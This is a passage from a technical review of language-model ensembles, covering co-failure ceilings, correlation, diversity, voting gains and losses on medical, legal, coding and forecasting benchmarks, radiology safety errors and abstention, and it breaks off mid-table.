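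*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this ceiling to calculate the most an ensemble could gain. A perfect selector would fix every error of the best single model except those that all the other models share, so its gain is the best model's error rate minus β. On MATH-500, the best of 67 models was wrong 16.4% of the time and β was 5.2%, so a perfect selector would have gained 11.2 percentage points.

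The 67 models came from 21 providers and ranged from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 took the two mathematics tests, but only 18 took the programming test, and the multiple-choice science result covers 52. The intervals below show the range of true rates consistent with so few cases.

| Test | Questions every model got wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
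| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| MATH-Hard, more difficult problems | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The two science rows show the effect of question format. Chen took 79 of the graduate-level science questions, removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers. In multiple-choice form, at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly. In free-response form, there were ten that no model answered correctly, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

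Guessing accounts for at least part of this. A model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. If 52 models did this independently, all of them would be wrong on only about one question in three million. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean that a few weak models guessed correctly, which doesn't help a vote and doesn't help a router much. To reach the multiple-choice ceiling of nearly 100%, a selector would have to recognize lucky guesses.

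The size of the mathematics figures is doubtful. Chen's best model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored 98% in Loo's test. With 15 samples, Gemini missed only two of the 500 problems, far fewer than the 17 out of 330 that every model failed. Some of the 17 probably reflect faults in the test, such as correct answers that the grading program failed to match, rather than problems no model could solve. Chen had already corrected one such fault, which had distorted one model's accuracy by 26 points. Model judges graded the free-response science answers, and Kohli's results suggest that agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it appears. The ceiling follows from logic, whatever the figures, but anyone applying it should measure β on their own questions and read the universal failures one by one.

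A real system may also fall far short of its ceiling. Chen tested four routers on 15 models and a mixture of easier questions. A perfect router would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best of the four achieved 9% of that gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another router, GPT-5 mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the single best model.

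### Why pairwise correlation does not reveal β

Researchers often describe an ensemble by the average correlation between pairs of models. Two ensembles can have identical correlations but very different co-failure rates.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 two-option questions. Each model is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10. The correlation is then 0.375 for every pair, close to the average Kohli measured. The shared errors could all fall on the same ten questions, with each model making ten other errors that neither of the others makes. β is then 10%, and the majority is wrong on those ten questions. Alternatively, the first and second models could be wrong together on one set of ten questions, the first and third on another set, and the second and third on a third set. All three models are never wrong on the same question, so β is zero, but the majority is wrong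 on all 30 questions.

Both cases have the same pairwise figures and the same effective number of voters, 1.7. In the first case, voting lowers the error rate from 20% for a single model to 10%. In the second, it raises the rate to 30%, although the ceiling is 100%. Pairwise correlation can't distinguish the two cases, and β alone is a poor guide to how well a majority vote will do.

Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any ensemble of three or more models, and tests how much it matters in practice. The test fitted a bell-curve model of shared difficulty, like the one behind the error floor, to the observed pairs of language models. On MATH-500, the correlation was 0.53 between errors and 0.78 between hidden scores. Using the hidden-score correlation, the bell-curve model predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the questions. They all failed on 5.2%, about 2.5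 times as many (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Fitting every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The discrepancy was absent for two language models and grew as more were added.

A small set of questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. If such questions make up a share s of the test, and on all other questions N models err independently with probability q, then β = s + (1 − s)qᴺ. As models are added, the second term shrinks toward zero and β approaches s, whereas the bell-curve model predicts that β falls toward zero. Faulty grading would have the same effect, because if the grading program can't recognize a question's correct answer, it marks every model wrong. Part of the excess on MATH-500 may come from faulty grading.

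Unlike Chen, Turkmen and colleagues found that the bell-curve model reproduced the observed number of simultaneous errors well. They tested 12 language models on a set of medical questions. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Chen found the largest discrepancies with many models and open-ended questions. Turkmen and colleagues used a smaller ensemble and turned each question into a yes-or-no choice, on which a guess is right half the time.

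### How much does diversity help?

Choosing different models can reduce the correlation between their errors, but the vote may be less accurate than the best model if some of the others are much weaker. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points worse on a difficult set of questions and 2 points worse on an easier one. Fortuna and Bertalanič made the comparison more favorable to voting by choosing the best five-model combination on half of their questions and testing it on the other half. Its members' errors had a correlation of only 0.37, well below that of repeated samples from one model. The vote scored 83.2%, 22 points above the average member but below the best one, which scored 86.8%.

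Combining different models helped when they were about equally accurate. On one benchmark, Chen compared three samples from the best model with single answers from three different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 in the first group and 0.42 in the mixed group. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was ahead in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

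Turkmen and colleagues tried to balance accuracy against overlap between models. They prove that if errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would be the most accurate models. For real models, they build the ensemble one model at a time, choosing whichever adds the most information about the right answer beyond what the others already provide. On the medical questions, this method selected two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. The five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. A method that penalized similarity more heavily added weak models, and its error rate stayed around 17.3%. The best model alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so careful selection gave only a small improvement.

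A company name is a crude indicator of how a model works. In Kohli's panel, the most highly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have different developers, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead looked for differences in the models' writing. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare them. When compressed together, two texts with similar patterns take up little more space than one alone. If each compresses to 1,000 bytes and the pair to 1,600, the distance between them is (1,600 − 1,000)/1,000, or 0.6. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison after shuffling the bytes of each text, and used the result to remove the effects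 of length and character frequencies. The adjusted distance reflected differences in how the models organize their responses.

Pairs of models that were further apart on this compression measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after accounting for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after accounting for the compression measure.

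Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose ensembles of five models. Under majority vote, the most diverse ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for randomly chosen ensembles of similar ability (interval for the difference: 0.35 to 2.17). Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4 per 100, and on the remaining questions no answer had a majority. About a third of the reduction in wrong answers came from the diverse ensembles giving no answer more often. When at least four of the five models had to agree, diverse ensembles answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they did answer.

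Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are more skeptical. They studied what happens when one model checks another, a common safeguard that fails if both accept the same false claim. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

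The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and diversity can reduce only the second. If both error rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated.

The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. This comparison used probes, simple classifiers trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some families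 contained only a single, weaker model, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without those families, false agreement still fell by only about one point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether its members came from the same family.

Operators can detect some of these shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Counting only the contradictions gave a lower bound of 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and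 reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

In these studies, models' errors are far from independent, and adding a weak model for variety usually does harm. The results on the value of variety among comparable models are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. Gorbett and colleagues call a drop from 9.8% to 8.9% negligible, but it is a relative reduction of about a tenth, the same size as the improvement that Tieman and Markou report as a success. The main disagreement is over whether an operator can rely on getting this improvement. Choosing models by developer produced it with only one of two probes, while choosing them by measured differences in their writing produced it on average over ten benchmarks.

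The studies also use different baselines. Tieman and Markou compared diverse ensembles with other ensembles, which leaves open whether a diverse ensemble would beat its best member. Kohli and Fortuna and Bertalanič compared ensembles with their best member and found little or no benefit from voting on questions with one right answer.

Combining different models helped more clearly with numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five mid-sized models for rough estimates of quantities. The combined estimates were off by 1.45 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five models alone. One model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but wrong multiple-choice answers can't offset each other in this way.

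Most shared failures remain even in the favorable results. The diverse ensembles that Tieman and Markou selected gave a tenth fewer wrong answers, but the share of questions that all five members got wrong fell by only 0.39 percentage points.

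## What gains have ensembles shown across benchmarks and fields?

An ensemble's score needs a baseline, and the two useful ones are the average member's score and the best member's score. The average is what an operator could expect from picking one of the models at random, and almost any reasonable ensemble beats it. The best member's score is what the operator would get by picking the right model. It is harder to beat, and running that model alone takes less compute than running the whole group. But this baseline is slightly too high, because researchers usually find the best model on the same questions they use for the comparison, so its score is partly due to luck.

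The choice of baseline can make an ensemble look better than it is. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested an aggregator on 200 multi-step factual questions. It scored 46.5% alone, 41.5% after reading answers from three weaker models, and 62.0% after reading answers from three stronger ones. When it read just one of the stronger models' answers, it scored 55.3% on average. More than half of the 15.5-point gain therefore came from reading one stronger model's answer, not from combining several. The gain is also measured against the aggregator alone, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble beat the best of the three stronger models.

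### Science: what averaging removes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which part of a model's error disappears when its answers are averaged. They collected 320 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Each response used a new random draw and a different set of examples in the prompt, and gave a probability for each answer option. The team averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 responses, then compared ten separate groups of the same size.

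Squared error shows the idea most simply. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability that averages μ over many tries and has variance v. A perfect model would always give it a probability of 1, so the expected squared error of a single try is

(1 − μ)² + v.

The first term is the squared bias, the part of the error that is the same on every try. The second is the variance, the part that changes between tries. Averaging E independent tries leaves μ unchanged and divides the variance by E, so the error becomes (1 − μ)² + v/E.

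If the correct answer gets an average probability of 0.7, with a variance of 0.08 across samples, the expected squared error falls by nearly half, from 0.17 with one sample to about 0.09 with 32. If the average is 0.2 with the same variance, the error falls only from 0.72 to 0.64. Choosing the option with the highest average probability would answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly, however many samples the system drew.

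As the formula predicts, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias did not change. They also found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. This also held when they compared a model's longer and shorter responses to the same question. Averaging should therefore remove a larger share of the error on problems that take long reasoning. Averaging is much harder to use with agents, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and try again.

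### Medicine: repeated tries and pooled answers

Asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer does little if its answers are already consistent. Simsek, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, asked five models 203 multiple-choice questions, five times each. The models, all versions available in January 2025, gave the same answer all five times on 94.6% to 98.0% of the questions. Taking each model's most common answer changed its accuracy by about half a percentage point in either direction.

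The team also took the most common of all 25 responses to each question as the ensemble's answer. This vote scored 84.2% (95% interval 79.2% to 89.2%), compared with 78.1% for the average model in the ensemble and 84.0% for the best, OpenAI's o1. The lead over o1 amounts to less than half a question.

The models differed somewhat in which questions they got right. At least one of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 was right on 183 questions, 12 more than the vote. But both were wrong on 20, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest overall, at 68.5%, but highest on diseases of the large intestine. Using the best model for each topic would have scored about 87%, although that figure relies on hindsight and one topic had only five questions.

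Agreement was a useful but imperfect guide to whether the vote was right. The most common answer was correct on 92.4% of the questions where at least 90% of responses agreed, and on 6 of the 11 where 50% to 60% agreed. Nine of the vote's 32 errors were on questions with at least 90% agreement.

Repeated sampling had more room to improve accuracy in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered each of 94 cases 20 times, choosing among five diagnoses based on medical images and a short description. The table shows how many cases each model got right.

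| Model | First answer | Vote of 10 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 65 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 43 | 44 |

Only Claude's improvement, from 48.9% to 55.3%, was statistically significant (P = 0.01). Even that result is fragile, because the baseline uses only one answer per case. If Claude's first answers happened to be worse than usual, part of the gain is a return to its normal level. Its average over all 20 tries would have been a steadier baseline.

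Ten tries instead of one raised Claude's token use from about 5,600 to 55,200 per case, or roughly 780,000 additional tokens for each additional correct diagnosis. Twenty tries with GPT-5 took 29 minutes per case, compared with 71 seconds for one, and produced one more correct diagnosis in 94 cases. Running the tries in parallel would reduce the time but not the token use.

Repetition was more useful for judging confidence. Han and colleagues checked whether the winning answer had a higher share of the tries when it was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong diagnosis, the right one had the higher share 79% of the time with Gemini and 74% with GPT-5, counting ties as half. With GPT-4o the figure was 58%, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance.

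### Medicine: weighted votes and ranked lists

An ensemble of four weak models showed the clearest gain over its best member. *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined four open models of about 13 billion parameters to answer three sets of medical questions. One method gave each model a fixed weight based on its errors in training. The other grouped the questions by similar content and learned separate weights for each group.

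On 4,183 MedMCQA questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 32.0%, the ensemble with fixed weights 35.8%, and the one with separate weights 38.0%. The gains were smaller on 11,269 questions about research abstracts, where the best model scored 95.3% and the two methods 96.2% and 96.4%. On 1,272 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the fixed weights scored 37.3%, the same as the best model, and the separate weights scored 38.1%, a gain of 11 questions that could be due to chance.

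An ensemble that beats its best member is less impressive when a better single model is available. On MedMCQA, the four models scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, while GPT-4 alone had scored 71% on a sample of 200 of its questions. The ensemble also took 6 to 12 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 2 for a single model. The figures need caution because MedAlpaca, one of the four models, scored 70% on a 200-question sample of the licensing questions but 37.3% on the full test, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain.

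Open-ended diagnosis gives an ensemble more room to improve, because a system can offer several possibilities. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three other models each ranked the five most likely diagnoses for each of 2,133 written case descriptions. The system matched different names for the same disease, then gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third and so on. It multiplied each model's points by a weight for that model's accuracy. With equal weights, a diagnosis that one model ranks first and two others rank third gets 1.67 points, which beats the 1.5 points for a diagnosis with one first place and one second.

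The combined list included the correct diagnosis more often than any single model's list, both overall and within each of the five most common medical specialties. When only the top diagnosis counted, the ensemble beat four of the models and roughly tied with the best. This difference makes sense because a diagnosis that only one model suggests can make a list of five but will rarely rank first. Zöller and colleagues chose the prompts and weights on one-fifth of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits, so the gain does not come from tuning on the test cases.

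Adding physicians improved the results further. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65%. Most models were more accurate than the average physician, but they agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so physicians could contribute correct answers that another model often could not. These models are now old, and the cases came from an educational platform whose editors may have left out both very common and very rare conditions. The team regards the measured gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

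### Law: a large group that trails its best model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a plain vote among 15 models fell well short of the best one. The models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Their most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, with a sampling error of about four points, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant, including over Claude Opus 4.5 at 86.9%, so its larger lead over the vote is unlikely to be chance.

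The vote could not pick the right answer on 27 of the questions, because at most three models got them right. The twelve or more wrong votes were divided among three options, so at least one wrong option had four or more. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues interpret this to mean that at least one model can answer almost every question, but that voting fails to recover those answers. Lucky guesses can inflate this figure, however. On Chen's multiple-choice science test, for example, if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions. The co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model missed, was 1.6% and is just as hard to interpret. Of the five questions behind it, one depended on a document missing from the prompt,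 one was ambiguous and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

Multiple-choice scores also overstate the models' ability. On 737 questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 on a correctness scale from 0 to 1.

### Software: when tests can pick the winner

Programming tasks often come with tests that show whether an answer works, so an ensemble doesn't have to rely on agreement among its models. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) used ten open models with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten candidate programs per problem. The ensemble chose ten of the resulting 100 to test, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed. A single model was also allowed ten tests.

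| Problems solved | Bugs in Java projects (525) | Competitive programming (454) |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 79.5 | 97.4 |
| Best model | 112 | 155 |
| Ten candidates most similar to the rest | 25 | 103 |
| One candidate from each model | 97 | 169 |
| Ten candidates chosen to differ | 164 | 160 |
| All 100 candidates | 205 | 185 |

On the Java bugs, choosing the most similar candidates solved fewer than a quarter as many problems as the best model. Models often write the same plausible but faulty repair, and ten near-copies of it all fail. Choosing candidates that differed from one another solved 46% more problems than the best model. With this rule, every possible pair of models beat its better member on all three benchmarks in the study. Taking the first candidates from both models did worse than the better model alone in 17 of 45 pairs on the Java bugs.

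The last row of the table is an upper limit because it allows 100 tests instead of ten. Passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct. The ensemble ran only ten tests, but it had to generate 100 programs, ten times as many as a single model.

Agreement worked much better in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (Mahmud, Duan and Yang, 2025), where the system submitted only one program, the candidate most similar to the others in text and behavior. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the ensemble reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4o, its best member. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the ensemble scored 50.2% and GPT-4o scored 43.4%.

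The two studies' findings can be reconciled. Variety helps when ten attempts are allowed, because only one has to work, but the safest choice is better when there is a single attempt. Mahmud and colleagues also compared what the programs did, so two correct programs could count in each other's favor even if their code looked different.

### Forecasts and judgments

Gains were small or absent where models had to judge events from imperfect evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes models that work out what happened in order to settle prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Their majority vote was right 82.93% of the time, 1.01 percentage points above the single-model baseline. If the models' errors had been independent, the gain would have been about nine points. The models often failed together because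 the evidence they retrieved was incomplete or misleading, and another vote based on the same evidence can't correct that.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared 20 models' assessments of new business ventures with how the ventures turned out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes (1 would be a perfect ordering). Averaging the three best models lowered the correlation to 0.69, and adding weaker models lowered it further. Only one pair of models did better than its stronger member, with a correlation of 0.77, and the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging helped with the rough numerical estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected, but these results show that it does not always help when the answers are numerical.

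### When does a vote beat its best member?

Five of these comparisons report accuracy for every member and for a vote with one answer per question. The table orders them by how far the best member was ahead of the average one. For the three medical sets that Yang and colleagues used, the vote is the one with fixed weights.

| Test | Average member | Best member | Best member's lead | Vote | Vote compared with best |
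|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical entrance exams | 29.3% | 32.0% | 2.7 | 35.8% | +3.8 |
| Research abstracts | 91.9% | 95.3% | 3.4 | 96.2% | +0.9 |
| Gastroenterology | 78.1% | 84.0% | 5.9 | 84.2% | +0.2 |
| US licensing exam | 27.4% | 37.3% | 9.9 | 37.3% | 0.0 |
| Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 15.9 | 84.3% | −6.2 |

In all five comparisons, the vote scored four to ten points higher than the average member. It also beat the best member when the models were close in accuracy, but not when one was far ahead. Five comparisons with different voting rules can't establish exactly how large a lead a vote can overcome, but the pattern matches Chen's finding that mixing models helps when they are about equally accurate.

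Weighting votes can prevent the worst results without producing a gain. On the licensing questions, MedAlpaca scored at least 12 points higher than the other three models, and the weighted vote scored the same as MedAlpaca alone. The Colombian vote lacked this protection because it gave a model with 57.7% accuracy the same weight as one with 90.5%.

Prompting one model in different ways is a weak substitute for adding comparable models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an effort to improve voting in a mathematics competition by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not work as hoped, and the accuracy of a single attempt mattered more than the variety of prompts.

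The other clear gains came from ensembles that returned several candidate answers instead of one. A list of five diagnoses or ten programs can include a correct answer that would have lost a vote, but this helps only if a physician or a test can later identify it.

An ensemble can also reduce wrong answers by answering fewer questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Tieman and Markou found that ensembles chosen for diversity gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than comparable ensembles. They also gave 1.2 fewer right answers, because 5.5 more questions ended without a majority. This may be worthwhile where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it appears as a loss if only accuracy is measured.

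The extra model calls make a vote harder to justify over its best member. The gastroenterology vote needed 25 responses per question to match one response from o1, and the Colombian vote used 15 and did worse than one response from Gemini. An operator who has tested the candidate models on their own questions and found a clear winner will usually do better to run that model alone. A vote is more attractive when the top models perform about equally well in testing. On the gastroenterology questions, the differences among the top four were not statistically significant, so an operator choosing in advance could easily have picked one that scored 77% or 79%. The vote would have protected against that mistake.

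## Do ensembles remove the errors that do the most harm?

A benchmark that counts every wrong answer equally can't show whether voting removes the dangerous ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using radiology questions whose dangerous options a radiologist had marked before any model answered. Their framework, SaFE-Scale (Safety-Focused Evaluation of Scaling), compares voting with other ways of improving answers, such as giving the model reference material.

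### Labelling the dangerous answers

The test has 200 text-only multiple-choice questions with 865 answer options. The radiologist labelled an option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. One question describes a newborn girl whose chest X-ray shows an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, a defect of the lung and its veins. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because each would lead to different treatment. The third, an overlapping condition, is not high-risk because choosing it would not by itself change the baby's care.

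The high-risk label applies to a third of all options, so its bar is much lower than that for a high-stakes failure, where even one occurrence is unacceptable. The label also depends on who assigns it. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first one's labels, marked 69% of the options as high-risk, and the two agreed on only 59.8% of options. The second radiologist also marked 269 of the first's 289 high-risk options as high-risk, so the disagreement was mainly about borderline options that only the second included.

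Thirty-four open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, answered every question under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model received only the question and its options. In the other five, it also received text such as an explanation by the radiologist or passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

### What voting changed

Self-consistency had almost no effect on dangerous errors. Eight of the models answered each question up to 20 times. Closed-book accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and the high-risk error rate fell from 9.4% to 9.1%, a drop of less than one question per model. Most of the accuracy gain came from the choice of baseline, since the average sample was right 79.8% of the time and voting added only 0.2 points.

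The instructions may have put self-consistency at a disadvantage. The models had to output only a letter, and those without built-in reasoning were limited to ten tokens, so they could not reason before answering. Fortuna and Bertalanič found similarly small gains when models answered before reasoning.

Wind and colleagues also tested four ensembles of three models each. The table shows the closed-book results. The last column gives the number of synchronized failures, dangerous or not, in which all three models chose the same wrong option.

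| Ensemble | High-risk errors, average member | High-risk errors, safest member | High-risk errors, majority vote | Synchronized failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models | 6.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Three large models | 7.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 10.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Different developers and sizes | 9.8% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Average | 8.5% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

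The ensembles averaged 7.4%, compared with 12.0% for all 34 models, which include some very small ones. The ensembles' own members averaged 8.5%, so about three-quarters of the difference came from using better models and only a quarter from voting.

The safest member of each ensemble usually did at least as well as the vote. The team tested ensembles in three conditions, which gave twelve comparisons. The vote made fewer high-risk errors than the safest member in one comparison, the same number in four and more in seven. The differences are small, since one question is worth half a point, and choosing the safest member after seeing the results favors it slightly.

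Voting reduced high-risk errors only slightly, and by roughly the same proportion as other errors. High-risk errors made up 45% of the average model's wrong answers and 43% of the ensembles'. Their share stayed between 40% and 47% in all six conditions, although the study's title stresses that safety and accuracy diverge.

Synchronized failures occurred on 5.9% of questions closed-book and on 6.5% with retrieved passages. The three large models gave the same wrong answer on 7.0% of questions. If they had erred independently, all three would have been wrong on about 0.4%. Any one of them would have made the same mistake alone, but the ensemble makes the mistake look confirmed. Wind and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they describe this as a failure mode that ensembles introduce.

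### What better evidence changed

The radiologist's explanations helped far more than voting did. The table gives averages over the 34 models. Dangerous overconfidence is the share of questions on which a model gives the same wrong and risky answer on nearly every try.

| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
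| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step research system | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The radiologist wrote each of these explanations to show why an already known answer was correct. In a question about artery stents, for example, the correct option recommends two antiplatelet drugs after the procedure, and the explanation says that guidelines recommend them. No clinic could use such explanations on a new case, because someone would have to solve the case before writing them. The 2.6% is therefore an upper bound on how much good evidence could help these models. Ordinary retrieval, which a clinic could use, removed about a fifth of the high-risk errors.

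Shared evidence can also make models fail together. On one chest question, 28 of the 34 models gave a high-risk answer unaided, and six did so with retrieved passages. All 34 did so after reading the same report from the research system, so adding more models to a vote would not have helped.

### Why dangerous errors survive a vote

Many models make the same dangerous mistakes. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models gave a high-risk answer when tested closed-book. Those questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for about 46% of all high-risk errors. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 gave a high-risk answer, so voting could not have produced the right answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a single plausible wrong option can attract every vote. Such options are common in medical tests,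 whose writers deliberately include conditions that resemble the correct diagnosis.

Models also repeat high-risk errors almost as consistently as correct answers. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking the same question up to 20 times. The score is 100% if every answer matches and falls as the answers vary more. On a four-option question, 19 matching answers out of 20 give about 88%, and 18 give just under 80%. When models answered closed-book, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. When they had the research system's reports, the averages were 96.8% and 93.0%.

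The team concludes that confidence can't serve as a safety filter. Similar average scores don't quite establish this, because a filter depends on how well the scores rank individual answers. Han and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers helped separate right diagnoses from wrong ones for some models. Still, the radiology results suggest that such a filter would miss most dangerous errors. A confidence score of 95% requires every repeated answer to match, and risky errors with at least that score occurred on 7.5% of closed-book questions.

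These rates apply only to text-based, multiple-choice radiology questions. Models that read the scans themselves could also misread the images, and models that write reports could make errors that no list of options contains. Models are also more likely to agree on a wrong answer when they choose from a short list. The study's tests ran in March and April 2026 and included no closed commercial models, so the strongest current systems would probably make fewer errors.

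### Declining to answer when votes are split

An ensemble can use disagreement as a warning even if its vote is no better than its best member. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when an answer seems untrustworthy. Suppose three models answer 1,000 questions, and the system answers only when all three agree:

| How the models vote | Questions | Majority vote | Unanimity required |
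|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 800 | Right | Right |
| Two right, one wrong | 100 | Right | No answer |
| Two give the same wrong answer, one right | 60 | Wrong | No answer |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |

Requiring unanimity cuts the number of wrong answers from 100 to 40. The 40 that remain are those on which all the models agree. The system passes 160 questions to a person, including 100 that the majority had right. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 wrong answers are dangerous, and that the models are unanimous on 15 of these. Requiring unanimity then removes 60% of all errors but only 25% of the dangerous ones.

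Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, model this tradeoff mathematically for repeated samples from one LLM. In their model, each question has a correct answer, one especially tempting wrong answer and other wrong answers. Bewilderment, η, is the chance that a sample gives one of the other wrong answers. Deceptiveness, δ, is the chance that a sample gives the tempting answer when it does not give one of those others. A sample is therefore right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ) and gives the tempting wrong answer with probability (1 − η)δ.

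The system answers only if at least k of n samples agree. Yield is the share of questions it answers, and trust is the share of those answers that are right. Raising k can never increase the yield or the total number of right answers, so any benefit has to come from trust. If all n samples must agree, the scattered answers drop out of the calculation, and trust on a question is

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))ⁿ).

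As n grows, trust approaches 100% if δ is below one half and 0% if δ is above it. The next table compares two questions under the same rule, with five samples and η = 0.3.

| Matching answers required | Chance of answering either question | Trust when δ = 0.2 | Trust when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 63.3% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
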